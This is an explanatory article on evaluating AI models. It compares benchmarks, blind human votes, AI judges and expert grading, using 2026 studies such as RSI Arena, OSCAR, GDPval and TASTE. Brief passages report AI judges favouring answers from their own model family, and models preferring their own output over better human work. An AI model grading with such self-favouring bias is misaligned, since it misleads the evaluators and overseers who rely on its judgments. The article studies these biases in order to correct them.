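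The more recent *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI agents up to six days each to turn the same NVIDIA base model, which had learned to continue text but not to hold a conversation, into a useful assistant. It then scored the ten resulting models on 20 benchmarks and invited people at a conference and online to vote on them blind. A summary of 12 capability benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, but the correlations for individual benchmarks varied widely.

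| Benchmark | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| WildBench (chat answers, scored by an AI judge) | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard (chat answers, scored by an AI judge) | 0.85 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 0.10 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | −0.30 |

With ten models, any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be chance, and both mathematics results fall in that range. A model's median answer length in characters had a correlation of 0.78 with its human rating, so length predicted the votes about as well as the 12 benchmarks did. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. WildBench and Arena-Hard may match human votes so well partly because AI judges also rate longer answers higher.

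The model trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the best score on the AIME mathematics problems, 66.7%, but voters ranked it eighth of ten. This happened because it had learned to reason at great length, which helps on a hard problem with a short answer. In 8.6% of its chat answers, however, the reasoning used up all the available space and the site had to prompt it for a final answer.

Benchmarks can also fail a model over something a reader would ignore. The program that scored GPQA Diamond looked for a last line of the form "Answer: X". One model omitted that line from 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, although guessing among the four options would give 25%. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried several scoring rules for ordinary multiple-choice questions on 31 models and found that scores matched human preferences best when a model could keep choosing until it got the answer right.

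### Why a good correlation can fail on two close versions

Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its own model and three more days to improve it, which is close to what a laboratory does between releases. Eight of the ten models improved in human ratings, measured against a fixed NVIDIA model that took part in both rounds. But the changes in benchmark scores had a rank correlation of −0.19 with the changes in human ratings. With only ten models, the uncertainty range is wide, roughly −0.7 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation is possible, but one as strong as the 0.73 between the models' overall scores is unlikely.

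The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters but scored lower on the benchmarks, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring programs read. It also became much more likely to help with harmful requests. Its score on StrongREJECT, a safety test on which lower is better, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Voters probably had little chance to notice this change because they were asking their own everyday questions.

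A high correlation across many models comes mostly from pairs that are far apart. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with human ratings, which have a standard deviation of 100 points. If two models are two standard deviations apart on the benchmark, the predicted gap in human ratings is 180 points, with a typical error of about 62, and the benchmark ranks the more popular model higher more than 99% of the time. For models a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the predicted gap is 9 points with the same typical error, so the benchmark ranks them correctly only 56% of the time.

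Laboratories most often need to predict preferences between successive versions, which are usually close, and benchmarks predict close contests least well. Rankings made from human votes have the same limit. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Arena's scores make contests between related versions look about 9% closer to even than they are, in log-odds. In the study's simulations, about 260 direct votes between two versions estimated their win rate with a typical error of 3 points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, however many the site collected. An evaluator with a large budget should therefore spend it on direct comparisons.

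A model's average score is also a weak predictor of how any one of its answers will score. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the average judged scores of 106 Arena models correlated at 0.66 with a benchmark index, but differences between models explained only 9% of the variation in scores. The rest came from variation within each model's results, such as differences in prompt difficulty or answer quality.

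Individual voters may also differ from the average. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study that calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 voters. These rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking, but 0.43 when the study used a different rating formula. Such a large change probably means there were too few votes per person, so the lower figure is weak evidence that individual tastes have almost nothing in common.

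### Thousands of answers, few surprises

Automated benchmarks are much cheaper per answer than human comparisons. In *RSI Arena*, each model answered about 33,000 benchmark prompts, counting repeats, but took part in only 213 to 276 accepted human comparisons, collected over four days. A laboratory can rerun the benchmarks on every new version with the same questions and scoring. To repeat a human test, it has to pay or recruit people again, and they may have become stricter in the meantime.

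Benchmark scores have a margin of error. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so Microsoft AI averaged four runs of MAI-Thinking-1. The choice of questions adds uncertainty too. On one set of tasks in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which test models on professional work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% ± 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% ± 4.9. If the errors are independent, the two-point gap has a margin of error of about ±7 points, so their order could easily be due to chance.

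The human voters in *RSI Arena* asked for more kinds of help than the benchmarks covered. Of the questions that could be sorted, analysis, explanations, facts, advice and mathematics each made up between 12% and 18%, while coding and writing each made up less than 10%. A benchmark tests only what its designers included, but tests it thoroughly. For example, one of the 20 benchmarks tested 485 times whether a model could find eight facts hidden in a very long document, which voters will rarely do.

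#### When everyone gets full marks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum, and it is then no longer useful for comparing them. MAI-Thinking-1's lead over Sonnet on AIME 2025 is 1.4 percentage points on a 30-question exam, or less than half a question. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A better model could not score noticeably higher. In biology, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer show differences between models, and that recent progress is concentrated in the hardest tasks.

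Evaluators respond by replacing saturated tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes a widely used index, now lists GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and MMLU-Pro as legacy tests, though all three appear in Microsoft AI's 2026 report. Replacing tests keeps an index informative but makes scores from different years hard to compare. Side-by-side votes don't saturate in the same way, because people can still prefer one of two correct answers, but the differences between answers can become too small to matter.

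#### When the questions leak

Contamination means that a model has seen test questions during training, so its score partly reflects memory. It can happen by accident because test questions appear on the internet and in public training data. Two of the agents in *RSI Arena* searched their training data and found benchmark questions. One of them, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, removed more than 200,000 rows over two days.

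Keeping the questions secret helps, and private tests make up 60% of the weight in Artificial Analysis's index, but outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. Such checks are worthwhile. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, reviewed eight benchmarks and judged one sound and three flawed, but had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

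A model can't easily memorize answers to prompts that voters have just written, but training on earlier votes is a different kind of contamination because it teaches the model what voters prefer rather than the correct answers.

Like an overall win rate, a single index hides differences between tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's combined index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A company that chose a programming assistant by the combined index would pick the model with the lower software engineering score.

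### Can an AI judge replace the voter?

An AI judge can grade responses to open-ended requests without an answer key, and it costs far less than a human judge. Many automated benchmarks already depend on AI graders, including nine of the 20 in *RSI Arena*.

Using language models as judges became popular in 2023 through MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on which experts compared six models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when both picked a winner, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker ones such as LLaMA-13B, so many of the pairs were easy to judge.

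Rankings made by AI judges can be very consistent and still differ from human ones. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) used AI judges to rank models in two ways, by comparing every pair of models and by comparing each model with a single fixed opponent. On average, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 95% of model pairs. The AI judges' rankings agreed with Arena's human ranking on only about 74% of pairs. Arena's voters saw different answers from the ones the AI judges compared, which may account for part of the gap.

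#### A judge that prefers whatever comes first

AI judges often favor an answer because of where it appears. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 model, shown the same pairs of answers in both orders, picked the first one more than 99% of the time.

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and average the results, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) did with about 25,000 Arena battles per judge. Averaging stops either answer from benefiting from its position, but it also makes the judge look less able to tell good answers from bad.

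Suppose a judge with no position bias would choose the better of two answers 60% of the time. Now give it a bias so strong that it picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. It will choose the better answer 93% of the time when that answer comes first and 14% when it comes second. The average is 54%, so a real difference has nearly disappeared. Liu and colleagues prove that when two answers are close in quality, averaging shrinks the judge's log-odds by a factor of about

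1 − D²

where D is the judge's chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its chance of picking the second. In the example, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the factor is 0.36.

Some ranking methods give less weight to judges that seem unable to tell answers apart. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate each judge's sensitivity to quality for this purpose. They show that treating all judges as equally sensitive biases the ranking. Collecting more judgments then narrows the confidence intervals around the wrong scores. But a judge that strongly favors answers in one position can look insensitive to quality when it isn't, and a method that ignores position would give it too little weight.

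OSCAR estimates the biases together with the models' strengths, much as style control does for human votes:

log-odds that A wins = sensitivity × (strength of A − strength of B) + position + length + family

Liu and colleagues applied a formula that gives each AI judge its own sensitivity and three biases, including any preference for answers from the judge's own family of models. They used it on 65,208 AI judgments from four collections. On MT-Bench, the AI judges had ranked an early Claude model first and GPT-4 second. After the correction, GPT-4 ranked first, and the order of all six models matched the order from human votes. The correction helped much less with individual votes, where accounting for position reduced prediction error by only about 1.5%.

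An AI judge's bias toward its own model family is harder to remove. Suppose a GPT judge and a Claude judge both rate a GPT answer and a Claude answer as equal. The answers may be equal, or the GPT answer may be better and both judges biased toward Claude. No amount of data from these two judges can show which explanation is correct. An evaluator needs judges from a family that has no model in the test.

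None of these corrections helps if all the judges share a taste that people don't have. Xu and colleagues note that their sensitivity measures how well a judge follows the judges' combined ranking, not whether that ranking is correct. Only human votes or independently checked answers can show whether it is correct.

### Asking experts to grade real work

In *GDPval*, which covered 44 occupations, experts compared each model's document with one produced by a professional in their field. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original 2025 test, as equal to or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as two experts agreed with each other (71%). The grader was also faster than the experts, who needed about an hour for each comparison.

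The same comparison gives very different results on other tasks. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. When the index was first published, the best AI agent did at least as well as the professional on only 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

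*GDPval* now has several automated successors. Artificial Analysis runs an adaptation, GDPval-AA, but reports it separately from its main index. That index gives 15% of its weight to AA-Briefcase, a private set of 91 office tasks scored partly on presentation. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize the selection of *GDPval*'s fields by their share of the economy, arguing that AI matters far more in some fields than in others. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity.

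#### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

GDPx ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in November 2026. Epoch AI got a different result that month when it graded six models by hand on tasks from its own work, using the standard it sets for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

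The gap may be less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's first round, in October, had 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. If the November round was about as large, and the difference between the two models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the 95% interval for the gap would be about ±13 points. If the difference varied by 30 points, the interval would be about ±20 points, and the gap could be due to chance.

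Benchmark results can also be expected, for good reasons, to differ from performance on real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmark designers favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. Real work also requires a model to gather the context that a benchmark question supplies. In the November tasks, models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so an AI judge might have missed the problem that the human graders found.

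Two careful evaluations therefore produced different winners, and a third produced a tie. Epoch AI's result is most relevant to organizations that do similar research and writing, while GDPx is more relevant to a chip designer.

### When even experts disagree

For some work, there is neither an answer key nor a reliable human verdict. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. They first had to find pairs on which experienced researchers agreed, and this took several steps:

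| Judgments included | Estimated agreement between researchers |
|---|---|
| First opinions | 53% |
| Opinions after discussion in pairs, if the researcher felt strongly confident | 68% |
| The same, for the final 92 pairs, with scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale | 77% |

Discussion helped partly because some disagreements came from misreading a proposal. The 77% figure describes people's performance on selected pairs with a clear difference. They would agree less often on typical pairs.

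The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. With an interval of about ±10 points, that is barely distinguishable from guessing, and most of the other models were closer to chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the strongest models on general benchmarks but scored close to 50%, so being good at carrying out tasks evidently doesn't guarantee being good at choosing between them.

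Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 belong to the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this happened because, when both proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

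A reader on the forum LessWrong reasonably objected to the test in *TASTE* because, by the reader's estimate, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model used little reasoning and could not search the web. The researchers and the model might both reach different verdicts with more effort. The test still supports the limited conclusion that a laboratory should not let current models choose its safety research on their own.

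### Matching the method to the decision

The best method depends on how large a difference the evaluator needs to detect and on who, or what, can recognize a good answer.

| Decision | Most useful evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 50 models to try first | Benchmarks and public rankings | Both are cheap and detect large differences |
| Whether a small change to a model broke something | A fixed automated test, run before and after | The questions and scoring stay the same |
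| Which draft version to send to human raters | AI judges from several families, in both orders | They can compare many drafts, and people check the finalists |
| Whether users will like a new chatbot version | Direct blind votes between the old and new versions | Benchmark changes may not predict them |
| Whether code or calculations are correct | Tests and answer keys | Voters often miss errors |
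| Whether to rely on a model for reports or legal work | Experts who check examples of that work | A clear, complete report can be wrong |
| Whether a version gives harmful help | Dedicated safety tests | Ordinary voters rarely ask for it |

AI judges and human votes work best together. An evaluator can have people judge a random sample of the pairs, measure how often the AI judge agrees with them, and check whether its errors favor one version. This last check matters because an AI judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can still pick the wrong version in a close contest if most of its errors favor that version, while one that agrees only 70% of the time can rank versions correctly if its errors are balanced.

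A company choosing between MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet 4.6 to repair software or work on a command line has good reason to try Sonnet first, because it scores higher on those tasks. The Copilot-style votes are nearly irrelevant to that work. They are more relevant to answering everyday questions, but they are too close to settle the choice, so price is a reasonable way to decide.
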